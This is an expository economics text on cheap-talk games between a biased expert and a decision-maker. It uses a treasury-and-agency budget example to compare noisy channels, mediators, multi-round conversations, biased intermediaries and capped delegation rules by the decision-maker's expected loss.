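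In some games the expert can supply the randomness himself. *When Can Communication Be Informative?* (Kamada and Siththaranjan, 2025) gives examples with finitely many states and actions in which advice is informative only if the expert chooses his message at random, and it is in his own interest to do so. Nobody then has to promise to keep a channel noisy. In the standard model, the expert's randomizing can't reduce the losses, because Crawford and Sobel showed that all the equilibria have the interval form, and the table's losses for cheap talk are already the lowest that any of these equilibria gives.

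### When interests coincide

Noise helps only by offsetting a conflict of interest. If the expert is unbiased and the channel is reliable, the expert can report the state exactly and the decision-maker loses nothing. Adding noise then makes her lose at least ε/12, because an error leaves her with no information.

If the expert simply names the state, the decision-maker allows for errors by moving her action towards 1/2. This gives the expert a reason to exaggerate away from 1/2, even though the two want the same thing. Blume and colleagues solve the problem by having the expert use only a tiny subset of the possible messages, so small that a random error never falls in it. The decision-maker can then recognize every error, and the expert can report the state exactly.

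This needs many spare messages. Suppose there are eleven equally likely states, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and only eleven messages. The expert can reveal every state only if the noise level is at most 1/9. With enough extra messages, he can reveal every state at any noise level below 1, because errors become unlikely to land on the eleven messages he uses. Hernández and von Stengel (2012) study the same problem with more general noisy channels, and show that the expert has no incentive to deviate from the code that is best for the decision-maker.

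Experts who learn by trial and error can introduce noise of their own. In the simulations of *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), an algorithm learns which messages to send by experimenting. It needs these experiments to learn, but they can keep it from ever revealing the state fully, even when it has no bias. When it is biased, though, both parties in the simulations do better than in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The algorithm's language keeps changing because it keeps trying to inflate its reports, but the language remains highly informative.

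### Limiting or charging for messages

A cap on the number of messages is simpler than a noisy channel and, like noise, makes communication less precise. In the standard model, however, it never improves the best available equilibrium. The expert already uses only a few messages, so a cap is either too high to matter or removes useful distinctions. At b = 0.05, for example, he can sustain three messages and the loss is 0.0159. A cap of two raises the loss to 0.0233.

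Limits on length work in the same way. An expert needs only one word to report "low" or "high", and a longer report would not make finer distinctions credible. The cap fails because the decision-maker still responds to a low message with the midpoint of the interval, so the expert is as tempted to exaggerate as before. A small vocabulary can even undermine a noisy channel. If only three messages exist and an error is equally likely to produce any of them, "high" may be an error too, and front-loading no longer protects it.

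Charging for messages does change the expert's incentives. Suppose that at b = 0.1 the agency must bear a cost c, measured in the same units as its loss, whenever it says "high". The indifference condition then puts the boundary at

1/2 − 2b + 2c = 0.3 + 2c.

A charge of 0.1 moves the boundary to the middle of the range and cuts the treasury's loss to 1/48, or 0.0208, well below the 0.0300 it can get with noise. But the agency pays the charge half the time, and its total loss nearly doubles, from 0.0408 to 0.0808. Smaller charges also leave it worse off than cheap talk. The right level of noise benefits both parties, so an expert would agree to it in advance, but he would accept such a charge only if someone compensated him or gave him no choice. A charge also works only if the expert minds paying it.

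Alonso and Rantakari identify games in which a single plain message is as good as any noisy channel, mediator or longer conversation. In one of them, the expert wants a fixed multiple of the right action, like an agency that always wants 20% more than it needs. The conflict disappears in state 0, where the agency needs nothing and wants nothing. Its lowest message therefore already leads to the action it prefers, and noise could only do harm. Its reports can be extremely fine near zero and become coarser as the need grows. The treasury's loss is 0.0175 with no intervention, even though this agency, like the one with a constant bias of 0.1, wants $10 million too much on average.

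## The case for a mediator

A noisy channel garbles every message in the same way, while a mediator hears the expert's report first and can decide how to treat it. He could round some reports and scramble others, or ask several rounds of questions. Surprisingly, no mediator does better than the best noisy channel in the standard model. Goltsman and colleagues proved this by finding the lowest loss that any mediator can achieve.

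### The mediator's problem

The revelation principle makes it possible to cover every procedure at once. Suppose the agency has worked out how best to respond to some procedure, however elaborate. Instead of carrying out that strategy itself, the agency could state its need to a mediator, who would play the agency's strategy for that need. The agency would gain nothing by misstating its need, because that would amount to playing the original procedure as if its need were different. It could already have done that, and its strategy was already its best response.

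The treasury's side works similarly. Whatever messages it hears, it chooses a budget, so the mediator can recommend that budget directly. The treasury then can't tell which messages led to the recommendation. But the budget was the best response to each set of messages that could have led to it, so it is still the best response.

A mediator's procedure is therefore a list of lotteries, one for each report the expert might make. After a report r, the mediator draws a recommendation y from the lottery p(y | r). The lotteries must meet the truth-telling and obedience conditions. Truth-telling now means that, in every state θ, the expert minimizes the expected value of (y − θ − b)² by reporting r = θ. Obedience still means that the average state, given each recommendation y, equals y.

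The mediator's problem is to find the list that meets both conditions and gives the decision-maker the lowest expected value of (y − θ)².

Suppose the bias is 0.2, so the agency wants $20 million more than the right amount. Under cheap talk it can say only whether it needs more than $10 million. The treasury then grants $5 million or $55 million, and its loss is 0.0608. Now let an independent budget office hear the agency in confidence and follow a published rule:

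- if the agency needs less than $20 million, the office recommends $20 million;
- if the agency needs more, the office recommends $60 million with probability 15/16 and $20 million with probability 1/16.

The treasury has good reason to obey, because each recommendation equals the average need of the agencies it concerns. Four-fifths of the $20 million recommendations concern agencies that need less than $20 million, and $10 million on average. The other fifth concern agencies that need more, and $60 million on average, so the overall average is (4 × $10 million + $60 million)/5 = $20 million. A $60 million recommendation can only concern an agency that needs between $20 million and $100 million, a range that averages $60 million.

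The agency has good reason to tell the truth. If it needs exactly $20 million, it would like $40 million, which is equally far from both recommendations. It prefers $20 million for certain if it needs less than that, and the lottery if it needs more. The treasury's loss under this rule is 0.0533.

### The lowest possible loss

No mediator can improve on 0.0533 at this bias. Let L be the decision-maker's loss and let ℓ₀ be the expert's loss when the state is 0. The argument of Goltsman and colleagues implies that every rule meeting both conditions satisfies

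L = b(1 − b)/3 + ℓ₀/3.

The derivation starts from obedience, which implies that each recommendation equals the average state given that recommendation. The remaining error is therefore uncorrelated with the recommendation, so the variance of the state, 1/12, is the sum of the variance of the recommendations, V, and the decision-maker's loss, L. This gives L = 1/12 − V. For the same reason, the covariance between the state and the recommendation is V.

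Truth-telling links the expert's losses in different states. Let ȳ(θ) be the average recommendation after a report of θ. If the state rises slightly, the expert's favourite action rises with it, and his loss changes at the rate −2(ȳ(θ) − θ − b). His report changes too, but a small change has no first-order effect on his loss because he was already making the best report. His loss in any state therefore follows from his loss in state 0:

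loss in state θ = ℓ₀ − 2∫₀^θ (ȳ(s) − s − b) ds.

Averaged over all states, this equals ℓ₀ + 2V + b − 1/6. Obedience also makes the expert's average loss equal to L + b², as under cheap talk. Setting the two expressions equal and replacing V with 1/12 − L gives 3L = ℓ₀ + b − b², the formula above.

Since ℓ₀ cannot be negative, L is at least b(1 − b)/3. A rule reaches that bound exactly when an expert in state 0 gets his favourite action, b, for certain. At b = 0.2, the formula accounts for all three outcomes considered so far:

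| Arrangement | Action in state 0 | Expert's loss in state 0 | Decision-maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |
| Cheap talk with two messages | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.0608 |
| The budget office's rule | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0533 |

To compare two arrangements, one therefore only has to know what each gives an agency that needs nothing. Goltsman and colleagues compare this with the revenue equivalence theorem in auction theory, in which a seller's expected revenue depends on who wins the item and on how well the bidder with the lowest valuation does. Here the welfare of the lowest type is enough, because the obedience constraint determines the rest.

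The formula also shows why mediation stops working at a bias of 1/2. Truth-telling requires that the average recommendation not fall as the state rises, so in state 0 it cannot exceed the overall average of 1/2. If b is larger than 1/2, the expert's loss in state 0 is at least (b − 1/2)². The formula then gives L ≥ 1/12, so the decision-maker does no better than with no advice.

### Why the mediator has to randomize

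Suppose the budget office never randomizes, so each report leads to one known recommendation. The agency then chooses a budget from a fixed list when it chooses its report. It would face the same choice if it sent its messages straight to the treasury, so every rule of this kind reproduces an equilibrium of ordinary cheap talk.

An office that passes everything on therefore adds nothing, and neither does one that leaves out details, because the agency could leave them out itself. Goltsman and colleagues note that censoring may help when both parties have private information. The mediator can then compare the two reports to decide what to withhold, which neither party could do alone.

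In the example, the improvement depends on the 1/16 chance that the mediator makes the low recommendation for an agency with a large need. Without that chance, the treasury would respond to the low recommendation by granting $10 million. An agency that needed slightly less than $20 million would then claim to need more than that, since it would rather have $60 million than $10 million.

At this bias, the office's rule gives the same result as the best noisy channel, whose noise level is also 1/16, or 6.25%. Goltsman and colleagues show that the channel designed by Blume and colleagues reaches the mediation bound at every bias below 1/2. Blume and colleagues had proposed it as an improvement on cheap talk but had not proved that no mediator could do better. In the standard model, then, a mediator who hears the report before garbling it has no advantage over a channel that garbles messages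 regardless of their content.

Other rules also reach the bound. If two rules are optimal, a mediator can choose between them by a private coin toss. The expert will still report truthfully, the decision maker will still follow the recommendation, and the combined rule will still be optimal. In general there is a continuum of optimal rules.

### The same outcome with different promises

The best channel and the office's rule give the agency the same chance of each budget at every level of need, so each party's loss is the same under both. The two arrangements differ in whom the parties have to trust and what they have to trust them with.

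With a noisy channel, no third party learns anything about the agency's need, but the agency and the treasury have to trust the noise level and share the front-loaded code. A mediator makes their part easier, because the agency only has to tell the truth and the treasury only has to follow the recommendation.

In return, they rely on the mediator to randomize as announced and to keep the report secret, and both promises are hard to keep. If the agency needs $90 million and the random draw is unfavorable, the office must recommend $20 million, knowing that this is $70 million too little. An office that cared about the quality of the budget would want to correct the figure. The treasury would be tempted to read the report, since an exact and truthful one would cut its loss from 0.0533 to zero.

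The office can reduce that temptation by asking for less information. Under the rule above, it only has to know whether the agency needs more than $20 million. A treasury that secretly read that answer would cut its loss only to 0.0433. The revelation principle implies that a full report does no harm if the mediator keeps his promises, but not that he needs one.

### Replacing the mediator with a conversation

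When the bias is at most 1/8, Krishna and Morgan's two-round conversation can replace the mediator. It depends on a random draw called a jointly controlled lottery. Wolitzky (2024) gives a simple version in *Lecture 4*, from a game theory course at MIT. Both parties name a number from 0 to 99 at the same time, add the two numbers and keep the last two digits. If one of them picks at random, every result is equally likely whatever the other does. Neither can gain by choosing differently, so they don't need a trusted third party to toss a coin.

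Wolitzky works through the method at b = 0.1. In the budget case it goes as follows:

1. The agency says whether it needs more or less than $20 million. At the same time, the two parties hold a lottery that succeeds with probability 5/9.
2. If the agency has said "less", the treasury grants $10 million whatever the lottery's result.
3. If the agency has said "more" and the lottery fails, the conversation ends and the treasury grants $60 million.
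4. If the agency has said "more" and the lottery succeeds, the agency also says whether it needs more or less than $40 million. The treasury grants $70 million or $30 million.

Suppose an agency needs exactly $20 million but would like $30 million. If the lottery always succeeded, the agency would say "more", then "less than $40 million", and get $30 million. The risk of ending up with $60 million removes the advantage of doing this. If the agency says "less", its loss is 0.2² = 0.04. If it says "more", its loss is zero after a success and 0.3² = 0.09 after a failure, which also averages 0.04. The agency is therefore indifferent between the two, as it must be at a boundary.

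An agency with no need is certain to get the $10 million it wants, so the formula gives a loss of 0.1 × 0.9/3 = 0.03, the same as with the best channel or mediator.

The conversation requires no promise about a channel and no confidential report, but the two parties must stop talking after a failed lottery. At that point the treasury would like to know whether the need is above $40 million. Most agencies would also gain by telling it, since only those that need between $35 million and $55 million prefer the $60 million grant. But if the parties expected to keep talking after a failure, the lottery would no longer deter an agency with a small need from saying "more".

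Goltsman and colleagues prove that when the bias is above 1/8, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds reaches the mediation bound. To reach it, an agency with no need would have to receive b for certain. In a conversation, everything the agency says goes straight to the treasury, and the agencies receiving b would then be exactly those that need between 0 and 2b.

At b = 0.2, that means every agency needing less than $40 million receives $20 million. An agency just below that limit would like almost $60 million. If it claims to need more, and always chooses the claim that implies the smallest need above $40 million, it is sure to get between $40 million and $70 million. It prefers any of these budgets to $20 million, so it lies. In general, the agency gains by lying when the largest budget it could get this way, (1 + 2b)/2, is less than 2b above its favourite budget of about 3b, which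 is true when b > 1/8.

A mediator avoids this problem because he can also recommend $20 million for a few agencies with large needs. That raises the average need behind the recommendation, so only agencies that need less than $20 million have to accept $20 million for certain.

Krishna and Morgan found another equilibrium in which conversation beats a single message, for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.354). Wolitzky notes that the best conversation for biases above 1/8 is still unknown, and that he knows of no informative one for biases above 0.354. Mediation, by contrast, helps at any bias below 1/2. Goltsman and colleagues leave open whether a conversation with no fixed limit on its length could match the mediator.

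### Garbling without a confidant

A third party can also act before the expert learns the state. Alonso and Rantakari report that Blume (2012) reached the mediation bound with a device that first sends each party a private signal. The expert then learns the state and sends a single message.

A simple arrangement of this kind would work at b = 0.2. Before the agency learns its need, a clerk gives it two code words from a long list, one for "less than $20 million" and one for "more". The clerk also gives the treasury one word, which is the agency's word for "more" with probability 15/16 and otherwise a word the agency does not have. The treasury grants $60 million if the agency sends the treasury's word and $20 million if it sends any other. The treasury therefore treats one "more" in sixteen as a "less", as under the budget office's rule. The clerk never learns the agency's need, but has to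 keep each party's words secret from the other.

The decision-maker can also garble the expert's message herself. Whitmeyer (2020), in *Bayesian Elicitation*, studies a decision-maker who commits in advance to seeing only a noisy signal of it. In his main example, a company's chief operations officer must decide whether to close a local branch, which is viable with probability 2/3. Her payoff is 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one.

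The branch manager knows whether the branch is viable and must decide whether to buy new equipment. Making the right decision for the branch's condition is worth 1 to him, but having the branch stay open is worth 2. If the chief could see his decision, a manager with a failing branch would copy what a manager with a viable branch would do. She would learn nothing from the decision, so she would keep the branch open and be right two-thirds of the time.

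She does better if she sees only a middle manager's summary. The middle manager always reports "fine" if the branch manager invested. If the branch manager did not invest, the middle manager reports "bad" half the time and "fine" the other half. A branch manager whose branch is failing now gets 2 if he invests, because the branch stays open but the investment is wrong. If he does not invest, he gets 3 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages 2, so he is willing to make the right choice and not invest. After "fine", the branch is viable with probability 4/5, so the chief keeps it open. After "bad", she knows it is failing and closes it. She is now right with probability 5/6.

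This example differs from cheap talk because the message is an investment, which has a cost of its own. By promising to limit what she sees, the chief does as well as she could by binding herself to a decision rule. Whitmeyer proves that this is true whenever the decision-maker has only two actions and cares about the message only for what it reveals.

In the standard model, where she can choose any action, such a promise does exactly as well as a mediator. A mediator could follow any filter she could adopt, so no filter can do better than b(1 − b)/3. The best noisy channel is one such filter, so she can reach that bound. But she has to keep herself from looking at the original message once it exists. In Whitmeyer's example, the chief could not credibly promise to ignore the investment if she could observe it directly.

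### Mediators with interests of their own

All these mediators follow instructions, but a real intermediary may have preferences about the outcome and no way to commit to a procedure. Without that commitment, a mediator who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants is useless. In the budget office example, an office that shared the treasury's aims and heard that the agency needed more than $20 million would always recommend $60 million, which would remove the random element that produced the improvement.

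Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, study messages that pass through a chain of self-interested intermediaries. They show that intermediaries cannot improve communication in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where nobody randomizes. Each message from the expert then leads to a single action, so the expert could do just as well by speaking to the decision-maker directly. The order of the intermediaries makes no difference, and a stronger bias in any of them can only reduce the set of possible outcomes.

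None of this holds once intermediaries randomize. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, had already shown that for any bias of the expert there is a self-interested mediator who serves the decision-maker as well as the best neutral one. Mechtenberg and Münster (2012), in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction as the expert…*, explain that this mediator's bias must be opposite to the expert's and of a specific size. Ivanov also found that a self-interested mediator with no bias, or with a weaker bias in the expert's direction, cannot improve on direct communication.

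At b = 0.2, the right mediator is an office that wants to spend $20 million less than the treasury does. If the office hears that the agency needs more than $20 million, the average need is $60 million, so the office wants the treasury to spend $40 million. That is halfway between its two possible recommendations, $20 million and $60 million, so it is indifferent between them and willing to randomize without having promised to. If it hears that the agency needs less than $20 million, it strictly prefers to recommend the smaller amount.

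The size of the opposing bias follows from formulas that Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada give in their *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011). If the mediator wants m less than the decision-maker and makes one of two recommendations, the lower one is 1 − b − 3m. It must equal b to reach the bound, so

m = (1 − 2b)/3.

This applies when the expert's bias b is between 1/8 and 1/2. At b = 0.2, the mediator's opposing bias should be 0.2, and the mixing probability is exactly 1/16. At b = 0.4, the opposing bias should be only 0.067, so a more biased expert requires a mediator with a smaller opposing bias.

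The match does not have to be perfect. At b = 0.2, an office that wants between $15 million and $25 million less than the treasury can improve on cheap talk. If its opposing bias is below $15 million, the randomizing equilibrium is worse than cheap talk, though the parties can still use the cheap-talk equilibrium. If the bias is above $25 million, the office would prefer the smaller recommendation whatever it heard, and even the two-message equilibrium of cheap talk would no longer exist.

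An office that is indifferent between two recommendations also has no reason to choose the smaller one exactly 1 time in 16. Ambrus and colleagues answer that a little uncertainty about the mediator's bias can replace deliberate randomizing. Suppose the agency and the treasury know that the office wants to spend roughly $20 million less, but not the exact amount. After hearing of a large need, offices more frugal than some cut-off always recommend $20 million, and the others always recommend $60 million. If the uncertainty is small, some cut-off produces almost the right odds, whatever the exact distribution of biases.

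With this kind of uncertainty, even a mediator who leans the same way as the expert can be useful. Mechtenberg and Münster study a case with four equally likely states, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The mediator may be unbiased or may want an even higher action than the expert does, and only he knows which. Suppose the expert's bias is 0.55, and the mediator is unbiased with probability 0.8 and has a bias of 1 otherwise. If the expert communicates directly with the decision-maker, the expert can reveal only whether the state is 0, and the decision-maker's loss is 0.5.

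With the mediator, the expert reports "0", "1" or "2 or 3". An unbiased mediator passes the report on, while a biased one raises "0" to "1" and "1" to "2 or 3". The decision-maker knows the mediator may be biased and responds to the three messages with actions of 0, 0.8 and about 2.36. An expert in state 0 would prefer 0.8 to 0, but if he reports "1", a biased mediator may push the action up to 2.36. He therefore tells the truth, and the decision-maker's loss falls to about 0.27.

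With these odds, this equilibrium exists only if the expert's bias is in a narrow range, between 0.5 and about 0.58. In this model, the mediator helps only if direct communication would already convey something. Ivanov's model, where the mediator's bias is opposite to the expert's, has no such limit. At b = 0.3 or 0.4, that mediator allows advice where a single direct message would convey nothing.

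If the only available intermediaries are strongly biased, using two at once can prevent them from destroying information. Ambrus and colleagues give an example in which the expert's bias is 0.1 and two intermediaries each have a bias of 0.8. Either one alone would always pass on the higher message. If the expert tells both at the same time, the decision-maker can compare their messages and assume that the state is 0 if they disagree. In the budget case, a disagreement would lead to a grant of nothing, which both intermediaries would hate, so both pass on what they heard. The loss returns to the cheap-talk level of 0.0308 but goes no lower, and this result depends on the treasury assuming the worst possible state after a disagreement that should never occur.

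## The case for committing to a decision rule

A binding rule can always reproduce the results of the best mediator. Goltsman and colleagues point out that an expert who tells a mediator the truth will also be truthful when the same recommendations are binding, because he faces the same lottery over decisions after each report. At any bias between 0 and 1/2, a binding rule can also do better than the best mediator, because it does not have to meet the obedience constraint, which requires the decision maker to be willing to follow each recommendation.

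The budget office's rule for a bias of 0.2 shows why a binding rule helps. To make the treasury accept a grant of $20 million for agencies that needed less than that, the office also had to recommend it for one in sixteen of the others. A binding rule can drop that lottery and grant $20 million to every agency that needs less than $20 million and $60 million to every other. Agencies still tell the truth, because one that needs exactly $20 million would like $40 million, which is halfway between the two grants. The treasury's loss falls from 0.0533 to 0.0453. The best binding rule at this bias reduces it to 0.0293.

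### Any budget up to a ceiling

In the standard model, the best rule gives the expert any action he asks for, up to a cap of 1 − b. With a bias of $10 million, the cap is $90 million:

- an agency that needs less than $80 million asks for $10 million more than it needs, and gets it;
- an agency that needs more than $80 million asks for $90 million, which is as close as it can get to what it wants.

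In states below 1 − 2b, the decision-maker loses b² every time, which contributes b²(1 − 2b) to her expected loss. The remaining states cover a range of length 2b with the cap at its midpoint. Her expected squared error there is (2b)²/12, or b²/3, and this range has probability 2b, so it contributes 2b³/3. Together,

loss = b² − (4/3)b³.

At b = 0.1, the treasury's loss is 0.0087, compared with 0.0300 under the best mediator or noisy channel. Its typical miss is about $9 million, and it never misses by more than $10 million. The agency gains even more. Its loss falls from 0.0400 with the best mediator to 0.0027, because it gets exactly what it wants four times out of five, though it would still prefer no ceiling.

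*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a condition that determines the cap. The cap should equal the action the decision-maker would choose knowing only that the state is high enough for the cap to bind. If the cap starts to bind at state t, it equals t + b, and the decision-maker would choose the average state above t, which is (1 + t)/2. The two are equal when t = 1 − 2b, which puts the cap at 1 − b. As the bias grows, the cap falls and binds in more states. At a bias of 1/2 it binds in all of them, and the treasury grants $50 million whatever the agency says.

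### Why no other rule does better

Jain and Roy give a short proof for rules that do not randomize. Any such rule amounts to a menu of actions from which the expert picks the one closest to his favourite. Let e be the amount by which that action exceeds his favourite, so that e is negative when he gets less than he wants. The decision-maker's loss is then

(b + e)² = b² + 2be + e².

She can lose less than b² only in states where the menu holds the expert below what he wants.

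Removing options from the middle of the menu does not achieve this on average. Suppose the treasury refuses to grant anything between $40 million and $50 million. Agencies that need $30–35 million now settle for $40 million, which is better for the treasury, but those that need $35–40 million move up to $50 million. The average squared miss across both groups rises from 100 to about 108 (in millions of dollars, squared). In general, e averages zero across a gap, so the 2be term cancels out and e² adds to the average squared miss. A minimum budget doesn't help either, since it only raises grants that are already too large.

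That leaves the top of the menu, where the expert has no higher option to move up to. A ceiling gives many states the same action. In a state at distance u from the ceiling the decision-maker loses u² instead of b², which is an improvement only if u is less than b. Even if she gained in every state within b of the ceiling, her total saving would be

∫ (b² − u²) du from −b to b = (4/3)b³.

No menu can therefore bring her loss below b² − (4/3)b³. A cap of 1 − b reaches this bound because it binds in exactly the states within b of 1 − b.

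### Delegation, with and without a ceiling

A treasury that grants every request up to $90 million has in effect let the agency set its own budget within a limit. Economists have studied the problem this way since Bengt Holmström's 1977 dissertation. Holmström treated letting an expert choose from a set of actions as equivalent to asking the expert for information and promising to follow a particular rule in acting on it.

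Accounts differ on what Holmström proved. Ball and Gao credit him with proving that an interval of permitted actions is best in the standard model. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, write that he proved that a best set exists but considered only intervals and did not work out which was best. Melumad and Shibano (1991) solved the uniform case. They also allowed the bias to vary with the state, and found that if it varies strongly enough, the best menu has only two actions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, gave more general conditions for an interval to be best, and showed that one is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough. They applied the result to the regulation of monopolies and to legislative rules.

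Delegation can be worthwhile even without a ceiling. In the standard model, the finding of Dessein (2002) that it beats cheap talk when the conflict is not too large follows from two formulas. Full delegation costs the decision-maker b², while cheap talk with N messages costs 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. With two messages, the second expression equals b² + 1/48, and with more messages the coefficient on b² is larger than 1. Delegation therefore wins whenever cheap talk conveys anything at all. (Ivanov's reversal of this ranking requires control over what the expert learns.)

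If the bias b exceeds about 0.289 (b² > 1/12), the treasury does better to ignore the agency than to delegate fully. At b = 0.3, full delegation gives a loss of 0.0900, compared with 0.0833 with no advice. A ceiling of $70 million reduces the loss to 0.0540.

*Relational Delegation* shows that a ceiling improves on full delegation at smaller biases too. Without one, an agency that needs $95 million would spend $105 million, more than the treasury would ever want. Dessein finds that keeping a veto instead is typically worse for the decision-maker than giving up control completely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

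### Why the best rule does not randomize

A mediator can improve on cheap talk only by randomizing, but the best binding rule involves no randomness. This is not obvious, because the agency dislikes risk. The treasury could offer modest budgets with certainty and attach risk to larger ones, which would give the agency less reason to ask for too much and let the treasury grant less on average.

Goltsman and colleagues show that the risk adds more to the treasury's expected loss than it removes. Under the capped rule at b = 0.1, each agency that needs less than $50 million gets $10 million too much. If the treasury cut each of these agencies' average grant by $1 million, the excess would fall to $9 million. Since these agencies make up half of all cases, this would reduce the treasury's expected loss by 0.00095.

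But each of these agencies would now gain by claiming to need slightly more than it does. To prevent this, the treasury has to make grants riskier as the claimed need rises. At a claim of $50 million, the variance must be 0.01, or a standard deviation of $10 million. Grants for larger claims must be at least as risky, or an agency that needs $50 million would claim more. Across all agencies, the added variance raises the treasury's average loss by at least 0.0075, about eight times what it gains.

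The same comparison holds for other cuts. Lowering the average action by d in all states up to s gains the decision-maker ds(2b − d), but she loses at least ds(2 − s) from the variance. When b is at most 1/2, 2b is at most 1, while 2 − s is more than 1, so the loss is always larger than the gain. The full proof by Goltsman and colleagues covers every lottery. A mediator has to accept the loss from randomizing because only randomness can make a recommendation acceptable when it would otherwise be too high. A decision-maker who has bound herself can grant the higher amount without randomizing.

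### The temptation to break the promise

Every request below the cap reveals the agency's exact need, so the treasury would like to grant $10 million less than the agency requests. This would reduce the treasury's loss by b², or 0.01. The treasury faces this temptation after every request below $90 million, which is four requests out of five.

The treasury faces no such temptation at the cap. When it receives a request for $90 million, it learns only that the need is between $80 million and $100 million. The average is $90 million, so the treasury wants to grant exactly what the rule prescribes. Asking the agency for more detail would not help, because the agency's bias is half the length of that range, and at that level neither cheap talk nor a mediator can convey anything. The treasury therefore has no difficulty keeping to the cap, but it finds it hard to grant smaller requests unchanged.

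If it expects to face the same problem again, its own interest may be enough to make it do so. Alonso and Matouschek study a long-lived decision-maker who deals with a new expert in each period. If she ever overrules one, later experts stop trusting her, and she is left with cheap talk from then on. She keeps her promise if the gain from breaking it once, b², is no larger than the value of all the better decisions she would lose. That depends on how much weight she gives to the next period relative to the current one. In the standard model, their condition gives these figures:

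| Bias (b) | Gain from breaking the promise once | Benefit per period of keeping it | Smallest weight on the next period that sustains the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0032 | 3% |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0222 | 31% |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0315 | 56% |
| 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.0087 | 95% |

A treasury that sets a budget every year and faces an expert with a bias of 0.1 would break its decision rule only if it were very short-sighted. At a bias of 0.4, the temptation to break the rule is 16 times as large and the benefit of keeping it is less than half as large, so only a very patient treasury would keep it.

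A decision-maker who is too impatient for the full rule can still make smaller concessions. Suppose b = 0.1 and the agency trusts the treasury to grant $2 million more than its best estimate, but no more. The agency then reports as if its bias were only 0.08, which allows three messages instead of two. Even counting the concession, the treasury's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0267.

The expert might also make the promise. If the agency could bind itself to report its need exactly, the treasury would set the right budget and lose nothing. The agency would lose b², or 0.01, which Goltsman and colleagues show is the best it can do as long as the treasury is free to respond as it likes. Alonso and Matouschek suggest that British civil servants may be in this position, because they stay in their posts while governments come and go. A patient enough expert in a long career would tell each government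 the truth, even if he disagreed with its policies.

### When she cannot bind herself

Many decision-makers cannot make a binding promise, and many will not deal with experts often enough for reputation to replace one. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, note that the power to transfer authority is rarely absolute in practice. A firm's owner can let a manager decide on investments and overrule him the next day. *Relational Delegation* describes delegated decision rights as "loaned, not owned", a phrase it quotes from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy.

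Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, observe that it may be too expensive to prove in court what the expert told the decision-maker, and that giving him formal authority may mean selling him assets she needs for other purposes. They therefore study a weaker kind of commitment, in which she can rule out certain actions in advance but makes no promise about how she will choose among the rest. This commitment requires only that her final decision be verifiable.

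At b = 0.1, the best list they find has five budgets: $10 million, $30 million, $50 million, $70 million and $90 million. An agency that needs between $10 million and $30 million recommends $30 million. The treasury infers an average need of $20 million and would like to grant that, but $20 million is not on the list. Since $10 million and $30 million are equally far from it, the treasury is willing to follow the recommendation. The treasury's loss is 0.0113, slightly more than under full delegation and far less than the 0.0308 under cheap talk.

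For small biases, the loss is about 4b²/3, compared with about b² for the capped rule and b/3 for cheap talk. Above a bias of about 0.197, a restricted list beats full delegation. Kolotilin and colleagues suggest that this explains why many universities allow themselves only two decisions at the end of a probationary period, tenure or dismissal. A university that could also defer the decision or offer a pay rise without tenure would get less informative recommendations from its departments. Firms can impose similar restrictions with software that blocks certain transactions.

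If the treasury can make a binding promise, a ceiling is easy to write down and check. An auditor needs only the ceiling, the agency's request and the amount the treasury paid, not what the agency really needed. A mediator's promise to randomize is much harder to verify, because a single recommendation is consistent with almost any set of odds. However, the treasury must estimate the agency's bias to set the ceiling.

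Jain and Roy propose a fiscal rule of this kind, in which the ceiling on an agency's budget depends on the official economic forecast. Because the agency's bias grows when the outlook improves, the rule leaves it less discretion in a boom. In their main example, committing to such a rule cuts the treasury's expected loss from 0.0243 to 0.0067.

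## How much each method is worth as the conflict grows

The table below shows the decision-maker's loss in the standard model when everyone keeps the promises each method requires. The best noisy channel and the best mediator share a column because they give the same loss at every level of bias.

| Bias (b) | Cheap talk | Best noise or mediation | Capped rule | Coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 | 0.0008 |
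| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0087 | 0.0033 |
| 0.15 | 0.0433 | 0.0425 | 0.0180 | 0.0093 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 | 0.0193 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0208 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The coarsening figures assume a single report and the best set of intervals. Other kinds of signal do better at some biases, so these figures are upper limits.

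Up to a bias of 1/4, coarsening the expert's information is by far the best method. Just above 1/4, it ties with cheap talk as the worst. The other methods keep some value until the bias reaches 1/2.

When the conflict is small, halving the bias from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves the loss under cheap talk, noise and mediation, but cuts it to about a quarter under the capped rule and coarsening. Cheap talk loses a good deal of information even when the expert is nearly unbiased, and noise recovers hardly any of it.

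A formula in Jain and Roy shows how little. If cheap talk can sustain at most N messages, the best mediator or channel improves on it by

(2N²b − 1)²/(12N²).

As long as cheap talk conveys anything, adding noise reduces the loss by at most b²/3, where b is the expert's bias. At b = 0.05 that limit is 0.0008, and the actual reduction is only 0.0001. Noise helps most at b = 1/4, where cheap talk has just stopped conveying anything and noise cuts the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0625.

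A binding rule saves the decision-maker b(1 − 2b)²/3 more than a mediator does. This advantage is largest at a bias of 1/6, where it is 0.0247. It is smaller at lower biases because less loss remains under the mediator, and at higher biases because even the best rule has to ignore much of what the expert knows.

The expert, here the agency, ranks the methods differently from the treasury. At b = 0.1, the agency loses 0.0027 under the ceiling and 0.0133 with five bands, so it would choose the ceiling, while the treasury would choose the bands. The combined loss is also smaller under the ceiling, 0.0113 against 0.0167. These differences matter if the expert can refuse to take part.

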